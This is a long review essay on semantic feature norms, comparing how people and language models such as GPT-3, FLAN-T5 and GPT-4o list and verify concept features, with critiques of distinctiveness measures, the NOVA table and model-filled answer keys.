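Nobody appears to have published the same colour test for the models of 2025 and 2026. In a related study, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), 21 models rated how strongly nouns relate to colour, touch, sound and other kinds of experience. On the five sensory scales, ratings from the best Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models correlated with human ratings at 0.84 to 0.89. The correlation for Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, a small open model, was −0.09.

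*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) is less encouraging. Models did poorly on its tests of sensory knowledge, especially on colour and shape, and those also trained on images did not do clearly better. But one of the tests uses groups of words such as "black", "sable" and "white", and a model can know that coal is black without knowing that sable is nearly the same colour. Liu and colleagues had noted that their own test does not examine this kind of knowledge.

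Larger models don't overcome every reporting bias so easily. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and captions. Caption writers seldom count things, say what is left of what, or mention what isn't there. In LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images, only about 0.1 percent of captions contain real spatial information, compared with 3.2 percent that contain the word "black". On tests of these skills, open models scored an average of 54 points below people, and the researchers found no sign that more data or larger models would close the gap. The models they name, OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, are no longer recent.

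Kamath and colleagues explain that colour is easier because a model can learn "black" from black shoes and apply it to a black horse, which is about the same colour. By contrast, "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

Hearts seem closer to colours in this respect. A model trained on text saying that animals have hearts and that cows are animals has enough information to infer that cows have hearts, even if hardly anyone writes it. I therefore expect any large current model to confirm this when asked.

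Kamath and colleagues also found that, for the same photographs, the instructions for two newer caption collections led people to use two to three times as much counting and spatial language as the instructions for an older one. Feature listing lacks this kind of comparison, which suggests that much of what people leave out depends on what they think the reader wants.

### GPT-3 describes 1,854 objects

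A model may leave out facts it has learned when it lists features. Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, asked GPT-3 questions such as "What are the properties of a chair?" for 1,854 objects. Before each question, the prompt showed three other objects with answers from the McRae norms. They ran all the questions 30 times with different examples, to imitate 30 participants, and then used software to merge synonyms and split compound answers.

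GPT-3 produced 102 features per object, or 67 after the researchers dropped features that appeared in only a few runs. The McRae norms have 13 per object and the Cambridge norms have 36.

Hansen and Hebart compared the kinds of feature that people and GPT-3 produced by labelling samples of 500 by hand, but they did not count how many of the human features GPT-3 also produced. People and GPT-3 both gave mostly encyclopedic facts and fewer perceptual features. GPT-3 gave more features about what things are for than the Cambridge participants did, but the difference from the McRae norms was smaller. We would expect this if GPT-3 had copied the style of its examples, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

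They also tested how well each set of features predicts people's judgments of similarity and relatedness. The table gives the correlations.

| Human judgments | McRae norms | Cambridge norms | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness of 55 word pairs | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Similarity of 26 word pairs | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Similarity among 317 objects | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The first two rows cover too few pairs for differences of 0.02 or 0.03 to be meaningful. In the third row, GPT-3 matches the Cambridge norms, and the two sets of features accounted for much the same variation in the judgments. GPT-3's lists were therefore as useful as human ones for predicting similarity, but they could still contain a different proportion of distinctive features.

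### A measure of distinctiveness in disguise

Hansen and Hebart report a figure that they call the share of unique features, which is the number of different features divided by the number of concept-feature pairs. It is exactly the mean distinctiveness of the listed features. If C concepts have a feature, it accounts for C pairs, each with a distinctiveness of 1/C, so its pairs always add up to 1. The sum over all pairs is therefore the number of different features, and

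mean distinctiveness = number of different features ÷ number of concept-feature pairs.

| | Concepts | Pairs | Different features | Mean distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae norms | 541 | 7,259 | 2,524 | 0.35 |
| Cambridge norms | 638 | 22,667 | 5,929 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3, all features | 1,854 | 189,126 | 63,467 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3, without rare features | 1,854 | 124,569 | 11,683 | 0.09 |

The first two values match the ones that Devereux and colleagues found for the 415 concepts the two norms share.

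GPT-3's low figure in the last row may reflect the size of its concept set rather than a tendency to list far more shared features than people do. The set has nearly three times as many concepts as the Cambridge norms, and C tends to grow with the number of concepts. If every feature's C had grown in proportion, the Cambridge figure of 0.26 would have fallen to 0.26 × 638/1,854, or 0.09, the same as GPT-3's.

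In practice it would probably have fallen less, because "moos" applies only to the cow however many objects are in the set, and new objects bring new features of their own. So GPT-3's lists may be somewhat less distinctive than people's. Hansen and Hebart also found that animals resembled one another more in GPT-3's features than in the Cambridge norms, which would be expected if GPT-3 had listed more of the features that animals share.

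This is weak evidence, because dropping rare features removes many that belong to a single object, and the software may have merged more phrases than a human editor would. With rare features kept, the figure is 0.34, but that includes thousands of odd phrases that GPT-3 produced only once or twice.

### Twenty-one models describe justice

Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two listing experiments on models at or near the frontier in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on smaller open models. They tested abstract concepts such as justice and theory, so their results don't carry over directly to concrete concepts such as cows.

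In the first experiment, ten people had given four associations, situations or properties for each word. The researchers used 293 of the words and asked each model for four answers, ten times over. A language model sorted the answers into sensory and physical features, social situations, feelings and inner states, and verbal associations. In the example from the instructions, the answers for "sympathy" are "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun", one of each kind. The automatic sorting matched the human coders' sorting about as often as two human coders agreed with each other.

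Feelings and inner states made up 32.5 percent of the human answers, and verbal associations made up 26 percent. The figures were 13.5 and 45 percent for GPT-5.4, 13.5 and 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 8 and 48 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each word, the researchers calculated the share of answers that fell into each of four categories. They correlated the model's shares with people's across the words, one category at a time, and averaged the four correlations to get the model's score. A model scores well if, for example, it gives many emotional answers for the same words as people do. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how well two groups of people would agree.

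| Task | Words | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, first experiment | 293 abstract | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing, second experiment | 235 abstract | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Listing, second experiment | 119 concrete | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Rating on 14 scales | 751 of all kinds | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Larger models were not reliably better at listing features. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, had the best score in the first experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.26. The models agreed with one another much more than with people.

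The ceiling of 0.97 in the first row, which the researchers had to estimate from published averages, is probably too high. Each word has only 40 human answers, so if a category makes up 30 percent of them, chance alone gives that share a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the true shares vary between words with a standard deviation of 20 points and the answers are independent, the shares from two groups of ten people would correlate at about 0.20² ÷ (0.20² + 0.07²), or 0.89. For the second experiment, the researchers had the individual answers and got a ceiling of 0.92, and the models were far below that too.

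Chlapanis and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts. The models did better on concrete words, but even there the best one reached only 0.53, compared with 0.92 for people.

They also tried to close the gap in several ways:

- **Longer lists.** When GPT-5.4 gave 12 answers per word instead of four, verbal associations fell from 45 to 35 percent, but feelings and inner states stayed at about 13.5. Santos and colleagues had found that people's early answers, too, lean towards word association.
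- **Different instructions.** Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.27 to 0.34 and did nothing for GPT-5.4. Telling them to draw on personal memories lowered all three scores.
- **Models without assistant training.** Two small models that had only learned to predict text scored higher than the versions trained to follow instructions, 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B and 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. These models needed extra examples in the prompt, which may have influenced the answers.

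In the rating experiment, the models read statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion" and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.76, not far from the 0.87 for people, and larger models generally did better. Because the two tasks used different words and categories, the researchers also compared them on the 93 words and three categories they had in common. Averaged over the 21 models, the scores reached 78 percent of the human ceiling in rating and 32 percent in listing. If the ceiling for listing is closer to 0.89, the 32 percent becomes 35 percent, still far below the figure for rating.

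### Listing and verifying in models

Rating resembles verification, because the experimenter supplies the question and the model only has to judge it. The contrast between rating and listing in models therefore resembles the one in people, who readily confirm that an animal has a heart but would never list it. However, the human contrast shows that people's lists leave out things they know, whereas Chlapanis and colleagues measured how far models' lists differ from people's. A model that listed features exactly as people do would score at the ceiling on both tasks and still leave out the heart.

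Their categories also can't show whether a list favours distinctive features, because "moos" and "has a heart" presumably both count as properties of the cow itself. The second experiment would have been a good place to check this, since participants and models were asked for clues that separate the word from similar ones.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* gives more direct evidence that models accept much more than they list. When GPT-3 verified features, it filled about ten times as many cells as its own lists had. GPT-3 evidently had the same kind of gap as people, though the size of the gap depends on how many times the researchers asked for a list, and they asked five times for each concept.

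The same study found that GPT-3's answers agreed less from one task to another than people's did. For people, similarities from the Leuven feature lists accounted for 96 percent of the variation in similarities from a task in which Americans chose which of two things was more like a third. Agreement with direct similarity ratings was also high, at 84 and 72 percent, even though the Leuven lists came from Dutch speakers two decades earlier.

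Newer models' answers also depend on how a question is put. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models everyday problems with distracting details, often numbers. The models tended to calculate with the numbers and overlook unstated requirements. For example, someone who wants to wash a car has to take it to the car wash, however short the distance. When the researchers removed the original framing, the models could often supply the missing fact. Wu and colleagues call this failure "salience bias", but it concerns the details of a problem, not the features people list for a concept.

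### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have compared the distinctiveness of the features that people and current models list for the same concepts. Such a study would be cheap. Researchers could give models the original instructions from a set of norms, collect 30 lists per concept, matched in length to the human ones, and process both sets with the same editing software and cut-off.

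Researchers scoring the lists should take C, the number of concepts that have a feature, from a verified table, because the lists have gaps. They should also compare each list with all the features that are true of the concept. In the toy set of cow, dog, robin and chair, four features are true of the cow: it moos (distinctiveness 1), has a heart (1/3), has four legs (1/3) and can be touched (1/4). Their mean distinctiveness is 0.48.

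| List for cow | Mean distinctiveness | Excess over all true features |
|---|---|---|
| moos, has four legs | 0.67 | +0.19 |
| moos, can be touched | 0.63 | +0.15 |
| has a heart, has four legs | 0.33 | −0.15 |

An excess near zero would mean that the lists don't favour distinctive features. People's lists should have a clearly positive excess, and the researchers would check whether models' lists have a similar one. They would then ask the same models about the true features they had left out. A model that omits the heart but confirms it when asked is like people, who know features they don't list, while a model that omits it and denies it lacks the knowledge.

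Thirty lists from one model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people, so the study should include several models. It should also avoid giving the models worked examples from the norms, because such examples may have shaped GPT-3's answers. The McRae and Cambridge norms have been online for years, so they may be in a model's training data, and the model could reproduce parts of them. The study should therefore include some concepts that are not in the norms and collect new feature lists for them from people.

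## Can the missing features be filled in?

Anyone can complete a fixed table of concepts and features by judging whether each feature is true of each concept, but the number of questions, which is the number of concepts times the number of features, stops most researchers. Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023) report in *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* that the Leuven norms cover 764 features for each of 129 animals and 1,262 for each of 166 artifacts. That makes 308,048 questions and, with four judges, more than 1.2 million answers. Also asking about artifact features for animals, such as whether tigers have wheels, and animal features for artifacts would nearly have doubled the work.

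The table that Suresh and colleagues published in 2025 has 6.4 million pairs. Having five people judge each pair would require 32 million answers. Participants in that study gave about 110 answers in five to eight minutes for $1.40. At that rate, the whole table would take 24,000 to 39,000 hours, or 12 to 20 years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $410,000. Language models are far cheaper. Oneata and colleagues paid $127.64 to have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer about 515,000 such questions, or about 40 answers for a cent.

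### A model that denied horses their eyes

In 2023, Suresh and colleagues tested whether a language model's answers were good enough to fill in the missing features. They used FLAN-T5 XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion parameters, and asked it about every pairing of the 295 Leuven concepts and 2,026 features, including those the judges had skipped, for a total of 597,670 questions. Each prompt gave two worked examples about books, then asked, for instance, whether "has two eyes" is true of dolphins.

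To compare the model with the judges, the researchers needed two numbers. The hit rate is the share of pairs marked true by the judges that the model also marked true. The false-alarm rate is the share of pairs marked false by the judges that the model marked true. The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives 1 and 16 percent gives −1. A model with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms therefore has a d′ of 2, and one that accepts true and false pairs equally often has a d′ of 0. Plain accuracy would mislead here, because most pairs are false and a model that always answered "false" would look good.

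FLAN-T5 had a hit rate of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and the researchers report a d′ of 2.11. The printed rates give a d′ of 1.99, a difference too large to come from rounding but too small to matter. The model's d′ was higher for artifacts (2.10) than for animals (1.48).

Some of the model's mistakes were bad ones, such as denying that a horse has eyes. Others are doubtful. For example, the researchers count the model as wrong for denying that a rooster lays eggs, but roosters don't lay eggs. The model often rejected "has six paws" where the judges had accepted it, probably because the Dutch word *poot* covers an insect's leg as well as a dog's paw, and "paw" is the wrong translation for a beetle. It also missed that various tools are for sale at Gamma, a hardware chain that Dutch speakers know.

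Some of the model's false alarms were features that at least one judge had accepted as true. For animals, the false-alarm rate was 19 percent when a feature counted as true only if all four judges had accepted it, and 13 percent when one judge was enough.

The researchers then tested which table better predicted people's similarity judgments. Participants saw a word such as "cobra" above two others, such as "gecko" and "spanner", and chose the one closer in meaning. When one option was much closer than the other, the tables did equally well. The judges' table did better when both options came from the same category as the first word, and the model's table did better when both were distant from it.

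The result for distant options is at least partly due to gaps in the judges' data. Nobody had asked the judges about artifact features for animals, so in their table a cobra has almost nothing in common with either a spanner or a pillow, and a choice between the two is close to random. The model had at least answered these questions. When the researchers kept the judges' answers and used the model's only for the concept-feature pairings that nobody had judged, they got the best predictions for both close and distant options.

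### Letting people's answers correct the model

Mukherjee and colleagues found another way to combine the two. Their method depends on the fact that features travel in groups. Animals with hooves tend to eat grass and have four legs, so the Leuven table, despite its hundreds of columns, mostly follows about ten underlying patterns. The method has four steps:

1. Reduce the human table to its ten main patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
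2. Ask FLAN-T5 every question about a new concept.
3. Find the mixture of the ten patterns that best fits the model's answers.
4. Read the concept's features off that mixture, and discard the model's own answers.

Suppose FLAN-T5 labels it true that a horse has hooves, a mane and four legs, but false that it has eyes. The best-fitting mixture will be close to those for donkeys and cows, which have eyes, so the corrected list for horses will include eyes.

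Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by leaving out one concept at a time and predicting its features. Agreement with the judges rose, more for animals than for artifacts, and it still rose reliably when the researchers withheld up to 70 percent of the human data.

The method makes each concept's features more like those of similar concepts. This helps with shared features such as eyes, but it should cause errors with exceptions, such as listing flying as a feature of a bird that can't fly. The method also needs a verified table to learn from. If researchers fitted it to the McRae norms, where hearts are almost never recorded, it would learn that animals don't have hearts and would remove that feature where a model had correctly added it.

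### From 20 features to 700

The most ambitious attempt so far is NOVA (Norms Optimized Via AI), a 2025 table by Suresh and colleagues. It covers 786 ordinary things, including the McRae and Leuven concepts. Fifty people listed features for them. Software merged nearly identical phrases, which left about 20,000 features, and the researchers kept a random 8,189 of them.

To find out which models to trust, they tested eight on pairs that people had judged. They excluded about 40 percent of the 10,545 pairs because the judges had disagreed on them, leaving 6,122.

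GPT-4o did best when its prompt included two worked examples. FLAN-T5 was the best of the seven open models, though it answered "true" too often. The researchers improved on GPT-4o's result by accepting a feature only if both models labeled it true, which raised d′ above 3.

FLAN-T5 therefore checked all the empty cells, and GPT-4o rechecked the ones FLAN-T5 marked true. The first two rows of the table are the researchers' figures, and the other two are calculated from the first row and the size of the table.

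| | People's lists | NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Features true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |
| Concepts per feature, on average | 1.9 | 67 |
| Mean distinctiveness (1/C) | 0.52 | 0.015 |

If the new entries are right, about 6,000 of the 8,189 features that looked unique in people's lists also belong to other concepts. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people know much more about concepts than earlier norms suggested.

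### How thin the starting lists were

Part of that contrast comes from the lists NOVA started with. If 50 people each described at most 75 words, they wrote at most 3,750 lists, or fewer than five per concept, compared with 30 in the McRae norms. The true number may be higher, because the participants produced about 25,000 different features. That would be nearly seven new features per list, which is a lot for a task meant to take 20 minutes, or 16 seconds a word. Either way, the researchers then dropped more than half of the features at random.

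As a rough calculation, suppose that each person has a 30 percent chance of writing "makes music" for any instrument. With five people, the chance that somebody writes it for the accordion is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, and the chance that both the accordion and the flute get it is 69 percent. The feature then has a 41 percent chance of being kept in the random selection, so the table lists it for both instruments only 28 percent of the time. With 30 people, a cut-off of five and no random selection, the figure is 94 percent.

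The human data in NOVA also has no cut-off, so one person's remark can fill a cell. The models checked only empty cells, so false remarks stayed in the table.

### What did the second model remove?

FLAN-T5 marked 534,010 empty cells as true. That is an average of 679 for each of the 786 concepts, or 699 including the 20 or so features that people had listed. The researchers report the same average for the finished table, after GPT-4o had rechecked those cells. If GPT-4o had rejected even a quarter of them, the average would have been about 530.

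Three explanations are possible. The figure of 534,010 may actually be the number that survived both checks, the average of 700 may describe the table before the second check, or GPT-4o may have agreed with almost everything. The last would be odd, because the second check clearly improved the results in the trial on 6,122 pairs. Counting the 1s in the final table would settle the matter.

When most pairs are false, a table can contain many false entries even if d′ is high. Suresh and colleagues report d′ but not the hit and false-alarm rates it is calculated from, and quite different rates can give the same d′. Each row below has a d′ of 3 and assumes that the models accept 8.3 percent of all pairs, as FLAN-T5 did.

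| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of accepted pairs that are really true |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7% | 21% |
| 75% | 1% | 89% |
| 46% | 0.1% | 99% |

In the first row, nearly four out of five added features are false. Requiring two models to agree should make false alarms rare and bring NOVA closer to the lower rows. But if the second model removed almost nothing, the false-alarm rate is about the same as for FLAN-T5 alone, which accepted too many features.

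The trial also left out the pairs people disagreed about, which made up 40 percent of the sample. If people would disagree about the same share of all pairs, the models decided more than 2.5 million pairs for which there is no agreed human answer to check against. Not all of these pairs are really in doubt, though. Even if every pair had an obvious answer, five judges who each pressed the wrong key 10 percent of the time would fail to agree on 41 percent of pairs (1 − 0.9⁵). The study can't separate careless answers from real doubt, such as doubt about whether alligators have ears.

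GPT-4o may also correctly accept features that most people don't know about, such as that an animal lives in a particular region. That is good for an answer key, but NOVA's 700 features measure what people know only where people would have given the same answers. The evidence that they would comes from the trial, in which a model was right if it matched a unanimous group.

### Accordions, flutes and geysers

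Suresh and colleagues also tested NOVA in a way that doesn't rely on any model's judgment. Thirty-one students chose which of two things was more similar to a third, in 1,424 sets of three. The majority's choice matched NOVA's prediction in 86.2 percent of the sets.

The researchers had picked sets on which NOVA and the people's lists made opposite predictions. In one, NOVA placed the accordion closer to the flute, while the lists placed it closer to the geyser. The lists were therefore right in the other 13.8 percent, a crushing defeat. But it can't tell us how much better NOVA is on ordinary comparisons, where the two tables often agree. If they disagree on a fraction *x* of all sets, and NOVA's lead on those sets is typical, its overall lead is

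*x* × (86.2 − 13.8) percentage points.

That is about 14 points if they disagree on one set in five, and seven points if they disagree on one in ten. The real lead may be smaller, because the researchers looked for concepts on which the two tables differed most.

A fairer comparison would have used norms from 30 people per concept, or a table that people had verified. Very few people who know all three things would think an accordion is more like a geyser than like a flute, and a list that implies this is mainly short of data. The 2023 study did use a verified table, and the model's answers did better than the table only for distantly related things.

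NOVA also beat FastText, a program that computes word vectors from text, which agreed with the students 60.4 percent of the time. This comparison is fairer because the researchers didn't choose the sets to make FastText fail, but FastText is old and weak by current standards.

### Extending the McRae and Cambridge norms

Other researchers have filled gaps in existing norms. Oneata and colleagues started from the McRae norms, which list teeth as a feature of tigers but not of cats. They dropped every feature listed for fewer than five concepts and merged similar ones, leaving 278 of the original 2,524. They then asked GPT-4o whether each feature was "a common trait" of each of 1,854 objects. The prompt defined the object to make clear which sense of a word such as "bat" was meant.

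In a check on ten features, GPT-4o confirmed 94 to 100 percent of what people had listed. This suggests that it misses little. But the check can't detect false alarms, which were FLAN-T5's weakness, because a model that answered yes to everything would have scored 100 percent.

They also report how many concepts have certain features before and after. The original McRae set has 541 concepts, and the "after" counts are larger partly because they cover more than three times as many objects. The percentages below assume that the "before" counts refer to those 541 concepts.

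| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| tastes good | 28 (5%) | 335 (18%) |
| lays eggs | 39 (7%) | 83 (4%) |
| is dangerous | 121 (22%) | 299 (16%) |

Two of the three features appear in a smaller share of the concepts in the new set. That set may have proportionally fewer birds and weapons, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o missed cases. Only a count on the concepts in both sets would show how many gaps the model filled.

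Dropping rare features also reverses the usual bias toward distinctive ones. "Moos" stays in the new table only if people listed it for at least five things, so most of the remaining features are shared. The table may still leave out "has a heart", because a model can fill in cells only for features that already have a column, and a feature gets a column only if enough people listed it for something.

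Misra and colleagues extended the Cambridge norms by hand for work on property induction, which tests whether a model that learns a new fact about robins will apply it to sparrows more readily than to zebras. Their table has 23,107 true pairs, or about 44 features for each of the 521 concepts, compared with about 36 in the original norms. If the share of true pairs were as high as in NOVA, their 3,735 features would give about 320 per concept. The two tables aren't strictly comparable, since NOVA kept near-synonyms apart and has different concepts. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the hand-made table is still missing many true pairs, that the models accept too many false ones, or quite possibly both.

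Any features still missing from the table are likely to cause errors in COMPS, the benchmark built on it, because COMPS pairs each concept that has a feature with a similar concept for which the table doesn't list it. If the table wrongly omits a feature for one animal, that animal is especially likely to become the "false" partner of its closest relative. He and colleagues reused the same 521 concepts and the same false partners in their 17-language version, so an omission in the English table becomes an error in every language.

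Filling the gaps can also create a problem. Misra and colleagues point out that in the completed table, being an animal, breathing and growing are true of exactly the same concepts. Many researchers test models by training a small program to predict a feature from the model's internal numbers. Because these columns are identical, a program that recognises animals also gets a perfect score for breathing and growing, whether or not the model has any information about either. Misra and colleagues avoid this by testing models on sentences such as "A dog can breathe" instead.

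### Features without end

Even a perfect judge couldn't list every true feature of a concept, because there are infinitely many. Murphy and Douglas Medin made this point in 1985, when they asked what plums and lawnmowers have in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on.

Such features are common in the model's answers in the 2023 study. FLAN-T5 often assigned artifacts features that the judges' table did not, such as "is not eaten", "is not poisonous", "is not a pet" and "does not lay eggs". All four are true of a spanner, for example. Each was included because someone had listed it when describing an animal or artifact, and the researchers then asked the model about it for all 295 concepts.

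The philosopher Nelson Goodman had put the problem in a stronger form in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). If belonging to any group of things counts as a feature, then every pair of things has the same number of features in common. In the toy set of cow, dog, robin and chair, the cow and the dog are together in four groups: the two alone, the two with the robin, the two with the chair, and all four things. The cow and the chair are also together in four groups, and so is every other pair. In a set of *n* things, every pair is together in 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

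Each thing is in eight of the 16 groups, and any two things share four, so the cosine between them is 4/√(8 × 8), or 0.5. If a table left out no features, a cow would be as similar to a chair as to a dog.

Nobody would accept most of these groups as features, so something other than truth has to decide which ones count, as Goodman argued. Murphy and Medin thought people's theories do this, meaning their understanding of how things work and why they are as they are. On their view, breathing is an important feature of cows because it helps explain how they stay alive, whereas weighing less than 10,000 kilograms doesn't help explain anything about them.

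So a table can be complete only for a chosen set of features. If Suresh and colleagues had kept all of their 20,000 or so features, the average would presumably have been about 1,700 per concept instead of 700, even though people's knowledge of the concepts would have been the same.

All these researchers took their columns from people's lists, which is a sensible way to choose them. This method rules out nearly all of Goodman's groups, because at least one person thought each feature worth mentioning. But it leaves the choice partly to chance, since a feature that one participant happens to list for one thing is then judged for all the others.

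### Using one model's answers to grade another

A table that a model has filled in is a convenient answer key for testing other models, but unless someone checks the key independently, the score measures agreement with the first model. Suppose GPT-4o's key is wrong on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, and we use it to score three models.

| Model being tested | Really correct | Score against the key |
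|---|---|---|
| makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| makes mistakes on a random 5% | 95% | 90.5% |
| makes the same mistakes as the key | 95% | 100% |

A model that copies the errors in GPT-4o's answer key scores higher than one that makes no errors. This matters more as models improve, because a model better than GPT-4o loses points wherever it corrects GPT-4o. Language models are also likely to share some mistakes, since they learn from much the same text.

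Oneata and colleagues used GPT-4o's table to compare models trained on images with models trained on text. The best image model, SigLIP, scored 50.1, and the best text model, Gemma, scored 49.8. If GPT-4o's mistakes resemble a text model's more than an image model's, using its table as the answer key could favour Gemma by more than that difference.

GPT-4o also wrote the sentences from which the researchers computed the text models' vectors for each word. A sentence such as "The lemon tasted sour" could have given away an answer, so the researchers also had GPT-4o write sentences that avoided the features in the key. Gemma's score fell only from 44.4 to 43.8 with these sentences, so leaked answers don't explain much of it. This control doesn't test the key, though, which was the same both times.

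People could check the key on the pairs where it disagrees with a model being tested. If these were 5 percent of the 515,000 pairs, having five people judge each one would cost about $1,600 at the rate Suresh and colleagues paid. This would miss any mistake shared by the key and all the tested models, so people should also judge a random sample of the pairs on which the key and models all agree.
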